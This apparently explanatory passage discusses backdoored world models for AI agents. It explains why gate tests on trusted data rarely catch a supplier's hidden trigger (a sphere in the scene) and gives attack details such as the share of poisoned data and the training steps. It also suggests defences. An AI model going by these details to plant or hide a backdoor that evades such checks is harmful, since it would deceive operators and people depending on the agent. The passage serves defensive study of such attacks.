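A gate would probably do no better with the same trusted data. Without the trigger, at most 0.05% of the agent's decisions on this task came close to the target action. A test of 1,000 ordinary decisions would contain fewer than one such decision on average, and it might not look unusual. Clean tests still make careless attacks easier to catch. When Huang and colleagues left out the part of the objective that preserves normal behaviour, the return without the trigger fell from 663 to 600.

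The gate can also miss a backdoor if the current model came from the malicious supplier. An updated copy can contain the same backdoor, so the two models will agree even on a scene with the sphere. Restoring the first saved version restores the backdoor as well. The defender needs an independently trained model for comparison, or a test that does not depend on the current model, such as adding irrelevant objects to a scene and checking whether the plan changes. In one test on r2Dreamer, the attack still reduced task success by 67% to 100% when the sphere was 2 cm from its training position, so a defender would not have to find the exact spot but would still have to try an object similar enough to the trigger.

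This supplier used 150,000 additional training steps and included the trigger in 30% of the data. An attacker who can only add false records has much less control, so TrojanWorld does not show that altering a tenth of a fine-tuning buffer could plant the same backdoor. But a gate can also miss any other fault confined to situations outside the trusted set. If the cart's trusted records all come from the middle of the track, a copy that is wrong only in the last metre before the dock will pass the prediction test. It will also pass the plan comparison unless a test plan goes to the dock.
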